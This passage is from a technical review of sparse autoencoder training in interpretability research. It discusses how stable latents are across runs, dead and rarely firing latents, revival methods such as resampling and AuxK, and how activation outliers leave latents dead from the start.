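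The descriptions of stable and unstable latents differ more clearly. Unstable latents in GPT-2 tend to respond to the surface form of text, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. Gerasimov and colleagues showed 100 labelled descriptions to GPT-5 and asked it to sort 100 new ones, half from each group. It sorted 88 correctly from the text alone.

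Stable latents have higher autointerp scores than other latents and are about 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect score. That ratio may exaggerate the difference between them. With 14 test passages, a latent whose description gives the right answer 90% of the time has a 23% chance of a perfect score, while one at 80% has a 4% chance. A ten-percentage-point gap in accuracy could therefore produce a fivefold difference in perfect scores.

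Unstable latents can also have clear descriptions. Paulo and Belrose show one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.10 and an unrelated description. They chose this example for its contrast, but also report that a significant fraction of latents found in only one SAE score highly.

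Gerasimov and colleagues set random samples of stable and unstable latents to zero to see how much each group matters to reconstruction. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. At the average firing rates, this removes about 1.6 times as many firings from the unstable group. But removing stable latents hurt both reconstruction and next-token prediction much more. The SAE's performance on GPT-2 therefore depends mostly on latents that other runs also find.

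Lim and colleagues tried to predict which latents are stable from a single training run. The best single predictor was crowding, the mean cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. It ranked stable latents above unstable ones in 82% of cases, and six statistics together did so in 87%. They had expected the opposite, that every run would have to learn the isolated directions. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions hold important concepts, which every run represents with many latents.

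The relationship changes during training, though. A classifier fitted at 50 million tokens was right in 94% of cases at that checkpoint, but in only 70% at one billion tokens.

### Several bases for one subspace

Two SAEs can share no latents and still reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose a language model represents some quantity as a point in a plane, with no preferred direction. An SAE can cover the plane with three latents whose decoder directions are 120 degrees apart, because any point is a nonnegative combination of the two nearest directions. A second SAE might learn the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Each latent's best match in the other SAE then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none count as shared. Both SAEs still reconstruct every point exactly, using at most two latents.

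*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give nearly the same latents, apart from their order and sign. In the plane example the SAE isn't identifiable, and no amount of training would make the two runs agree.

Gerasimov and colleagues think something like this explains many unstable latents. In samples of equal size, they found that unstable latents effectively span about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and stable ones about 620. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also describe the unstable latents in other runs well. A linear classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions works almost as well on another. The unstable latents of different runs therefore lie in much the same region, even though their individual directions differ.

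A region of 450 dimensions or more is still a large part of the space, so this is weaker evidence than it would be for a small subspace. To test whether the mechanism could work, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

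Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the value of 0.25. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine above 0.7 about a quarter of the time, so if 20 latents in each SAE pointed into the plane, nearly all of them would have a match by chance. The low value suggests that few latents pointed cleanly into the plane, or that most of them also contained parts of other features. The synthetic SAEs probably combined harmless ambiguity with real errors. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

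Lim and colleagues' result also appears to conflict with the other finding, since one might expect unstable latents to be crowded if they lie in a smaller subspace, but isolated latents are less stable. The two findings are compatible if unstable latents share a region but spread out evenly within it.

Low agreement between two SAEs doesn't by itself show that their decompositions are equally valid. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physical equations, interprets a mean matched similarity of about 0.35 as evidence of equally valid decompositions. But that similarity would be only slightly above chance in a layer with 128 dimensions, and two SAEs that had both failed to learn good directions could also produce it. Telling these cases apart requires evidence that both SAEs reconstruct well and that their subspaces agree.

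### Whether agreement measures quality

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report agreement between runs as a standard measure alongside reconstruction. The best support comes from a control by Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents still got high autointerp scores, but the share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of similarity thresholds. Researchers can therefore use agreement to detect a difference between trained and random models that average autointerp scores can miss.

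Gerasimov and colleagues also built SAEs from the most reproducible latents. They pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities, and briefly trained the result on about 2 million tokens. Explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE, and the mean autointerp score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, twice the difference Chanin found necessary for a reliable comparison. But some of these latents moved towards less reproducible directions during this training, so training on reconstruction can favour unstable directions.

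The comparison of SAE designs on GPT-2 points the same way.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Independently trained ReLU SAEs have the highest agreement but the worst reconstruction. The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explains about as much variance as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 and has more stable latents, but it uses almost three times as many latents per token. Dead latents can't inflate its agreement because the runs start from different weights. The same trade-off appears among TopK SAEs, where a higher $k$ improves reconstruction but lowers agreement, so selecting SAEs only for agreement would favor those that reconstruct poorly.

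Agreement can also be high for reasons unrelated to the language model. For example, a training method that always returned the same arbitrary directions would score perfectly. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so comparisons within that collection probably overstate how well latents would reappear with different seeds. Most of the experiments above also give every run the same data in the same order, which may increase agreement.

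Latents with similar directions don't always fire on the same inputs. Lim and colleagues' stable latents mostly do, with a median correlation of 0.90 between the values of matched latents. But *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that in one SAE design for the image model CLIP, matched latents had a mean decoder similarity of 0.69, while their values had a mean correlation of only 0.28.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched latents have the same effect on the network. In SAEs on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, Li removed a latent's contribution, separately removed its match from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Depending on the model, layer and SAE width, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. Hungarian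 matching gives every latent a partner, even a poor one, so many of the failures may involve latents with no real counterpart. No pair passed when the second SAE had frozen random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

A cheaper version of the test compares what the two latents add at the layer where the SAE reads the activations. The error is

$$\epsilon = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' values across all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall sizes of those values. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the lowest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so a pair can pass only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder similarity of 0.7 would have an error of at least 0.51 even if they fired identically, and would fail. This comparison mispredicted the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs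 in Li's first set of test images. The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore far above chance but too low to establish that two latents are interchangeable.

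## Dead and rarely firing latents in early autoencoders

In 2023, Anthropic researchers published an SAE with 4,096 latents, of which 4% were dead and another 7% fired on fewer than one token in a million. In a replication soon afterwards, about 60% of the latents fired rarely and formed a cluster that nobody could interpret. Later training methods leave far fewer dead latents, but it is much less clear whether the latents they revive are as good as the rest.

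### The firing-frequency histogram

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Each run took a million steps of 8,192 activations, or about 8 billion activations without repeats. They used this much data because latents trained on more of it seemed sharper and easier to interpret. This early claim that latents keep improving with training rests on the researchers' impressions, without scores.

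Bricken and colleagues plotted a histogram of how often each latent fires, on a logarithmic scale, to compare runs quickly. Many of the histograms have two humps. In one SAE, the first is near one firing per 100,000 tokens and the second near one per 10 million. On informal inspection, almost all latents in the first hump had a clear meaning, but almost none in the second did. The researchers named the second hump the ultralow density cluster, and they suspect it is an artifact of SAE training that reflects nothing in the language model.

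Bricken and colleagues' main SAE had 4,096 latents, of which 168 never fired on 100 million test tokens and 292 belonged to the ultralow cluster. They left both groups out of their interpretability tests, in which a blinded annotator gave the latents a median score of 12 out of 14, compared with 0 for the language model's own neurons. The latents' score therefore describes the remaining 89% of them.

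### How a latent dies

Unhelpful firings make a latent less and less sensitive, until no input brings its value above zero and it stops learning. In a ReLU SAE, almost nothing can revive a dead latent except a shift in the offset $b$ that all latents share. In a TopK SAE, a dead latent can also fire again if the values of competing latents fall far enough.

Bricken and colleagues found more dead latents with high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training. A high learning rate is especially risky for rarely firing latents because most SAE training uses the Adam optimiser, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the usual settings (0.9 and 0.999), one firing after a long silence immediately moves each of the latent's weights by about three times the learning rate. The movement adds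 up to about 32 times the learning rate over the following steps, as the averages fade. By comparison, a weight with the same gradient at every step moves by one learning rate per step. A single unhelpful firing can therefore make a rarely firing latent much less likely to fire again.

### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resetting them during training:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activations.
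2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with a probability proportional to its squared loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be drawn.
4. Set the latent's decoder direction to that input, scaled to length 1.
5. Set its encoder direction to the same input, scaled to a fifth of the average length among live latents, and set its offset to zero.
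6. Clear Adam's running averages for the changed weights.

A resampled latent initially points toward something the SAE reconstructs badly. Because its encoder direction is short, it fires weakly at first and has little effect on the other latents. Resampling put more latents in the interpretable hump and gave a lower loss than doing nothing or resetting dead latents to random weights. However, the loss jumps briefly at each reset, and training diverges if the resets come too often. Bricken and colleagues describe the evidence for their training choices as anecdotal because they made many changes at different times.

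The last reset came after 10% of training. Any latent that was dead at that point was reset, so the 168 dead latents in the finished SAE almost certainly fired after step 87,500 and died later. Latents keep dying during long training, and this schedule included no resets to revive them in the last 900,000 steps.

### A cluster with one shared direction

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 2 billion activations. It had no truly dead latents, but about 60% of them fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Removing these roughly 9,800 latents lowered loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

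Nanda's 60% is hard to compare with the 7% in the original because Bricken and colleagues used a cutoff a hundred times lower. Under Nanda's cutoff of one in 10,000, much of the interpretable hump in one of their SAEs would count as rare. But Nanda's rare latents formed a separate hump and seemed meaningless on inspection. Nanda suggests that the resets may explain part of the difference, since the replication gave rare latents random new weights instead of pointing them at badly reconstructed inputs.

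Nearly all the rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, with 97.5% of them having a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Their decoder directions had little in common. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, had a cluster with almost the same average encoder direction (a cosine similarity of 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflects something about the language model, but couldn't work out what.

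Nanda then trained a new SAE whose weights had to stay perpendicular to the shared direction. It also developed a cluster of rarely firing latents, but these shared a different direction.

A commenter on Nanda's post proposed that these latents are still in the process of dying. If a latent is no use for reconstruction, the penalty pushes its encoder direction $w$ and offset $c$ towards the values that make it fire as little as possible:

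$$\min_{w,\,c}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + c)\big]$$

The best $w$ puts nearly all the data on the side where the latent is inactive. It depends only on the activations, so every useless latent's $w$ should drift towards it, whatever its random start. Decoder directions have no common direction to drift towards. If training prevents latents from using the best $w$, they can use another that separates the data almost as well, which would explain why Nanda's fix failed.

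A dying latent would also decline more slowly as it became rarer, because a latent changes only when it fires. Suppose each firing makes a latent 10% rarer. Falling from one firing in 100,000 tokens to one in a million then takes 22 firings, spread over about 8 million tokens. The next tenfold drop takes about 82 million tokens, and the one after that about 820 million. A snapshot taken at almost any time would therefore include many latents at very low frequencies, even if none of them would stay there.

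The evidence on this hypothesis is mixed. Bricken and colleagues report that longer training kills more of the ultralow latents, as the hypothesis predicts. In their SAE, these latents also have strongly negative offsets, and the dot product of their encoder and decoder directions varies widely around 0, whereas it is close to 1 for useful latents. The commenter found the same pattern of dot products in Nanda's SAE, but the rare latents there did not have more negative offsets than the others.

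The rare latents also began to fire more often late in training, whereas dying latents should have fired less and less. About every 120 million tokens, Nanda reset every latent that fired less than once in 100,000 tokens. Around 1.6 billion tokens into training, the rare latents' firing frequency started to rise, and many passed the cutoff, so the code stopped resetting them. By 2 billion tokens, most fired between once in 30,000 and once in 10,000 tokens, and the frequency was still rising. Nanda nevertheless found the hypothesis fairly persuasive, and the question is hard to settle with this SAE because a bug let the lengths of its decoder directions drift.

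Nanda describes what seems to be a phase transition at 1.6 billion tokens, one of the few reports of an abrupt change in SAE training. The change was in how often some uninterpretable latents fired. The SAE's loss-recovered score kept improving throughout the run, and nobody has shown that its interpretable latents changed at the same point. The cluster of rarely firing latents may also not be typical. When Nanda used the same settings on a two-layer model, but trained the SAE on the feedforward network's output instead of its neurons, the SAE had truly dead latents but few that fired very rarely.

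### Training dead latents on what the others miss

Resampling happens a few times per run and changes a latent all at once, while ghost gradients and AuxK give dead latents a gradient at every step.

Jermyn and Templeton introduced ghost gradients at Anthropic in 2024. The training code runs the dead latents through a second forward pass, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. The exponential is positive and has a nonzero slope everywhere, so even a latent far below zero gets a gradient. The code scales the combined output of the dead latents relative to the residual, the part of the input that the live latents failed to reconstruct, and adds a loss for the difference between the two. Dead latents therefore turn towards whatever the SAE currently reconstructs badly, until they start firing under ReLU.

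Gao and colleagues describe AuxK as a similar method for TopK SAEs. It works as follows:

1. Flag a latent as dead if it has not fired in the last 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$ of the normal reconstruction.
3. Take the 512 dead latents with the highest values on this input, and let them reconstruct the residual as $\hat{r} = \sum_j z_j d_j$.
4. Add the error of that reconstruction to the loss with a small weight:

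$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|r - \hat{r}\|_2^2$$

The extra loss pushes the decoder direction of a dead latent in the selected group along $\tfrac{1}{16} z_j (r - \hat{r})$, so the latent learns from an input even when it isn't in the top $k$. Once it points in a useful direction, its value can grow until it enters the top $k$ by itself. The extra loss adds only about 10% to training compute, because the SAE has already computed the latent values.

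Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of latents dead in an SAE with about 2 million latents and $k = 32$. At their usual batch size of 131,072 tokens, AuxK selects dead latents 67 million times per step, or about 35 times per dead latent if the selections were spread evenly. In normal training, the average latent fires only twice per step. AuxK can still fail, most notably with latents that were dead from the start.

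### How the number of dead latents changes during training

Without countermeasures, latents in large SAEs tend to stop firing as training goes on. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own tests on GPT-2, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training. It then generally declined if they used AuxK or started the encoder directions parallel to the decoder directions. They credit most of the improvement to combining the two. At the end of training, 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead, which is more than a million.

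Simpler methods can work in smaller SAEs. Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 four times and had about as few dead latents as in their TopK SAEs, or fewer. They also noticed, without testing it systematically, that lowering the learning rate late in training reduced the number of dead latents. This decay can therefore also change which latents are alive when the SAE is scored.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, tracked the share of live latents throughout training. They trained TopK SAEs with AuxK on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model, using up to 2.4 billion activation vectors. This share rose during training, but much more slowly in SAEs with a low $k$, particularly the wide ones. Some of the sparsest SAEs never reached 90%. Among those that did, the data needed to reach 90% roughly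 followed a power law in $k$.

Validation loss levelled off after about 20 years of weather data, or 1.2 billion vectors. In the sparsest SAEs, adding latents did not measurably change the final loss, and MacMillan and Ouellette suspect this is because many of the added latents never became active. A flat loss curve can therefore make an SAE look fully trained when some of its latents have hardly begun to learn.

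### What counts as dead

Papers use different tests for whether a latent is dead, so their percentages of dead latents are hard to compare. The table shows the results of several of these tests for a latent that fires once in 5 million tokens on average.

| Source and purpose | Test | Result for this latent |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, resampling | no firing in 12,500 steps (102 million activations) | alive |
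| Bricken and colleagues, final count | no firing in 100 million tokens | alive |
| Bricken and colleagues, ultralow cluster | frequency below one in a million, with other unusual properties | rare enough to qualify |
| Nanda, resets | frequency below one in 100,000 | reset |
| Gao and colleagues, AuxK | no firing in 10 million tokens | dead 14% of the time |
| MacMillan and Ouellette, AuxK | not in the top $k$ for 5 million vectors | dead 37% of the time |

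The percentages come from treating firings as independent, so that the number in a window of $T$ tokens follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of no firings is then $e^{-pT}$, where $p$ is the firing frequency, here one in 5 million. In a window of 10 million tokens, the expected number of firings is 2, so the chance of none is $e^{-2}$, or 14%. In 100 million tokens, the expected number is 20, and the chance of none is about two in a billion.

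A real latent's firings aren't independent from token to token. A latent that responds to an unusual topic may fire five times in a single document and then not again for 25 million tokens. Its average frequency is the same, but the chance that it doesn't fire in 10 million tokens is now $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%. Under the test used by Gao and colleagues, this latent would count as dead most of the time, even if it has a perfectly clear meaning, and AuxK would keep training it to reconstruct whatever the live latents missed.

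When a window is measured in steps, its length in tokens depends on the batch size. A window of 1,000 steps covers 2 million tokens with batches of 2,048 tokens, but 131 million with batches of 131,072. The latent in the table would count as dead about two thirds of the time with the smaller batches and almost never with the larger ones.

A report of 5% dead latents therefore means little without the window of tokens over which firing was checked. A shorter window gives a higher count and makes the training code interfere with more latents that fire only rarely. Nanda reset every latent that fired less than once per 100,000 tokens because those latents seemed meaningless, but acknowledges that this stops the SAE from learning real features that are this rare.

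### Whether revived latents are good ones

A latent counts as revived as soon as it fires again, even if it contributes little. Nanda's SAE had no dead latents, but most of its latents contributed almost nothing. The number of live latents can therefore rise during training without any gain in interpretability.

The best evidence that revived latents are useful comes from measurements of whole SAEs. Bricken and colleagues saw more latents in the interpretable hump after they introduced resampling, and Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with many dead latents reconstruct substantially worse. At least some revived latents must therefore be useful. But neither paper scores revived latents separately, and an SAE with 500 good new latents and 500 bad ones would still show both improvements.

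Some resampled latents are likely to be worse, because each begins as a copy of one badly reconstructed input, which may contain several rare concepts at once. Further training has to separate these concepts, and this will be slow if the latent fires rarely. Because resets copy inputs, they can also make two SAE training runs briefly look more alike than they are.

AuxK has a different weakness, which is that it uses 512 dead latents together, so each can learn a small piece of the residual that means little by itself. Gao and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 get worse at capturing known concepts when $k$ reaches 512, because many of their latents then fire on a large share of tokens. Something similar could happen in the auxiliary reconstruction. It would do lasting harm only if the latents kept the directions they learned there after rejoining the main SAE. In the main SAE,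 at most $k$ latents fire on a token, so the pressure to specialise is much stronger.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by recording when each latent dies and revives, then comparing the autointerp scores of revived latents with those of latents that never died and fire equally often at the end of training. If the two groups fired at different rates, the comparison would mostly reflect how scores differ between latents that fire rarely and those that fire often.

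### Why rare latents are hard to score

The shortage of examples is worse for tests that need more passages than SAEBench does. Bricken and colleagues' autointerp test needs 64 passages on which the latent fires, 34 for writing a description and 30 for testing it. For a latent that fires once in 5 million tokens, collecting them would take about 320 million tokens.

If a description correctly predicts all four of a latent's test firings, the true share of firings it predicts could still be as low as 47% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If it correctly predicts 30 out of 30, that lower end rises to 90%.

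False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and its description fits all of those tokens plus 1% of all others. On a test where half the examples make the latent fire, the description is right 99.5% of the time. But in a million tokens of ordinary text, the description fits about 10,000 tokens, and the latent fires on only ten of them. A description with the same error rates would be fairly good for a latent that fires on one token in ten.

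Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each test example according to how common it is in ordinary text. Almost all the weight then fell on random passages, where the latents don't fire, and many latents' scores dropped close to zero. With this weighting, a few false alarms lower a description's score sharply, and the score favors descriptions so narrow that they hardly ever predict a firing. Neither version is clearly right for rare latents, because a balanced test scores overly broad descriptions too highly and a weighted one needs far more text to distinguish good descriptions from bad ones.

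Most researchers therefore leave the rarest latents out. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) trained SAEs on embeddings (vectors that each summarise a whole text) of medical passages and search queries. It describes a latent only if it fires on at least five passages and five queries, and scores it only if it also has a suitable test text. In an SAE with 3,072 latents, 2,379 met these conditions on the original dataset, so the scores exclude the other 23%. With $k = 64$, the average latent fires on about 2% of texts, which is about 5,100 of the 244,600 passages but only about 40 of the 2,000 queries, so a latent can easily fire on enough passages but too few queries.

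Rare latents have also had the least training, so one that scores badly may be either an artefact or a real feature that the SAE hasn't finished learning. One way to tell them apart is to keep training without resets and check whether the latent's directions settle and its frequency levels off, but this could take billions of tokens for the rarest latents.

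## Latents that are dead from the start and how they revive

Many dead latents fire on no input even before training begins. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traced this to the average activation of the network under study. With identical settings, the paper's SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Some dead latents revive quickly during training, and others very slowly or not at all. This is staged learning in the sense that the number of latents the SAE can use changes in stages, but that number doesn't measure how interpretable the latents are.

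### A constant shift in every latent's value

In some networks, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly the same on every input. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's encoder direction has a weight of 0.01 on the large entry, that entry adds 10 to the latent's value. The other entries together typically change the value by only about 1, so the latent fires on every input. If the weight is −0.01, the large entry adds −10 and the latent never fires. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that entry respond to what the input contains.

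The same reasoning works for any activations. At the start of training the offsets $b$ and $c_i$ are zero, so a latent's pre-activation (its value before ReLU or TopK) is just $e_i \cdot x$. If $\mu$ is the mean activation, this splits into two parts:

$$e_i \cdot x = \underbrace{e_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{e_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same on every input, and only the signal depends on the input. Simon and colleagues define outlier severity as the size of the mean divided by the size of the variation around it:

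$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations of the individual entries. At $\gamma = 15$, the mean is about 15 times as long as a typical deviation from it.

### How many latents start dead

The encoder directions start as random unit vectors, so in $d$ dimensions their cosine similarities with the mean have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ across latents, and a latent's signal has a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ across inputs.

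A latent is dead if even its largest signal can't lift it above zero. Among $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Simon and colleagues test on 100,000 inputs, which gives $C = 4.26$. A latent never rises above zero if its shift is below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts removes $d$ and gives

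$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to rank among the $k$ largest of $n$ on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is high, the shifts differ so much that nearly the same latents have the largest values every time. The bar is then the shift that only a fraction $k/n$ of latents exceed, which lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above zero. Putting this bar in place of zero gives

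$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

In an SAE with 8,192 latents, $k = 64$ and $\gamma = 15$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.284, so about 39% of the latents ($\Phi(-0.284)$) are always negative. The value of $t_k$ is 2.42, so about 98% ($\Phi(2.42 - 0.284)$) never rank in the top 64. The 98% includes the 39%, because a latent that never rises above zero can't rank in the top 64. The other 59% are sometimes positive but never large enough.

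| Outlier severity $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK (includes dead by ReLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |

As $\gamma$ grows, the first share approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. The second share approaches $1 - k/n$, or 99.2% in this example.

The few live latents aren't much use at first. At $\gamma = 15$ there are about 134 of them, and 64 fire on each input, so on average each one fires on nearly half of all inputs. A latent that fires this often can hardly represent a specific concept.

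The window used to define a dead latent matters less here than for rare latents. Testing on 10 million inputs instead of 100,000 raises $C$ to 5.2, which lowers the ReLU share at $\gamma = 15$ only from 39% to 36%.

### Untrained autoencoders on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on synthetic activations, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. The share of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$, close to the predicted curves. It followed the same curves whether they changed the mean or the variation, so the share depends on their ratio.

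They then compared $\gamma$ with the share of dead latents in untrained SAEs on 454 layers of 19 networks that process language, images, proteins or genomes. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents dead by ReLU and 0.89 for latents dead by TopK. This strongly supports the mechanism, because the formulas have no constants fitted to the data. However, the layers aren't 454 independent tests, since layers of the same network have a lot in common.

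The result also depends on how one measures $\gamma$. Simon and colleagues normalise each token's activations first, because tokens with very long activation vectors inflate the variation and hide the outliers. Without this step, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, an image model, is −0.61. The normalisation is justified because multiplying a token's activations by a positive number doesn't change which latents fire on it at the start of training.

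The ReLU formula predicts too many dead latents when the signals have heavy tails. In layer 29 of ESM3, a protein language model, the largest signal is typically 8 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3, so a latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations is alive even though the formula predicts that it is dead. In the layers of ESM3 with $\gamma$ between about 5 and 15, the formula overestimates the dead share by 5% to 15%.

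### The fast revival

Simon and colleagues mostly used synthetic data to study what happens during training. Each input was the sum of five directions, drawn from 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, plus a constant outlier in one entry. Their default SAE had 100 latents and $k = 5$, and training lasted up to 2 million steps of 4,096 inputs each.

At $\gamma = 20$, revival happens in this order:

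1. The latents most aligned with the mean fire on every input and learn to reconstruct it. Their values grow, so the bar for entering the top $k$ rises.
2. Once these latents reconstruct the mean almost completely, their values fall and the bar drops sharply. This happens around step 100,000.
3. Latents that were sometimes positive but never large enough can now enter the top $k$. Nearly all of them have revived by about step 200,000.
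4. The same fall in values pushes some live latents below zero, and these become dead by ReLU.
5. The latents that are always negative revive slowly over the remaining 1.8 million steps, and some are still dead at the end.

The new deaths in step 4 can offset the revival, so a flat curve of dead latents can hide a large turnover in which latents are alive. At $\gamma = 14$, the share of latents dead by TopK falls by 52 percentage points during the collapse, while the share dead by ReLU rises by 15. At $\gamma = 30$, the first share falls by 32 points and the second rises by 31, so the total number of dead latents barely changes. These counts put each dead latent in only one group.

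It isn't fully clear why the values fall in step 2. Simon and colleagues partly attribute this to the shared offset $b$ (the bias) taking over the reconstruction of the mean. But the bar also collapses when they freeze the bias, so there must be another cause. The decoder directions of these latents may turn towards the mean, so that smaller values can reconstruct it. For a mean of length 1,000, the latent values must add up to about 3,300 if the decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the mean, but only about 1,100 if the similarity is 0.9.

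### The slow revival

When the bias is frozen, latents dead by TopK still revive on almost the same schedule, so their revival doesn't depend on the bias changing. Latents dead by ReLU never revive, and their pre-activations stay exactly the same.

Only a change in the bias $b$ can revive a latent that is always negative, just as in a ReLU SAE. As $b$ approaches $\mu$, the shift disappears and the latent can respond to its input.

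The bias learns slowly when the mean is large. When $\gamma$ is 5 or less, it reaches about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it reaches about 90% when $\gamma = 20$, but only 50% to 70% when $\gamma$ is 30 or more, and 75% to 90% of the latents in those runs are still dead.

Simon and colleagues found two reasons why the bias learns slowly. The gradient on an encoder weight grows with the size of the input, and a small change in that weight has a large effect when the input is large. Neither is true of the bias. The live latents therefore capture the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have pushed the bias towards the mean. When they froze everything except the bias at $\gamma = 20$, it reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training it had reached only 87% after a million steps.

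The speed of revival depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead, as the formula predicts. But the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% are still dead in AlphaFold3 and 83% in ESM3. (The 72% quoted for AlphaFold3 at the start of the paper presumably comes from other training settings.)

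By a rough calculation, if training used Adam, the bias could cover only about 0.25% of the distance to the mean in 100,000 steps. A mean of length 80,000 spread evenly over AlphaFold3's 384 dimensions has entries of about 4,100. Adam moves each entry of the bias by at most about one learning rate per step when its gradient is steady, so at a learning rate of 0.0001, an entry can move by about 10 in 100,000 steps. Simon and colleagues measured less than 0.3% of the distance after that many steps in AlphaFold3 and two other real networks. All three showed the same sequence of fast revival, new deaths and a plateau.

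### Why AuxK helps only at moderate severity

AuxK is an added loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. In the version that Simon and colleagues used, a ReLU comes before the auxiliary reconstruction, so latents whose values are always negative before the ReLU still get no gradient from AuxK. It also doesn't noticeably make the bias learn faster.

AuxK prevents new deaths. It trains the latents that are dead by TopK while the bar collapses, which helps them stay above zero. On synthetic data, it prevents almost all new deaths up to $\gamma = 20$, where they would otherwise cancel about half of the revival. At $\gamma = 30$, the collapse is too steep for AuxK to prevent them. Most latents dead by ReLU at that severity were dead from the start, so preventing every new death would help little.

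These values of $\gamma$ don't carry over directly to real networks. Synthetic SAEs at $\gamma = 8$ have almost no new deaths for AuxK to prevent. In layer 24 of ESM3, which has a similar $\gamma$, AuxK reduced dead latents from around 75% to 25%. New deaths may be more common there because the mean is larger in absolute terms.

### Starting the bias at the mean

If a constant shift causes dead latents, removing the shift should prevent them. Mean-centering removes it by setting $b$ to the centre of the activations before training starts. With mean-centering, the share of dead latents on layer 24 of ESM3 starts near zero and stays there, even without AuxK.

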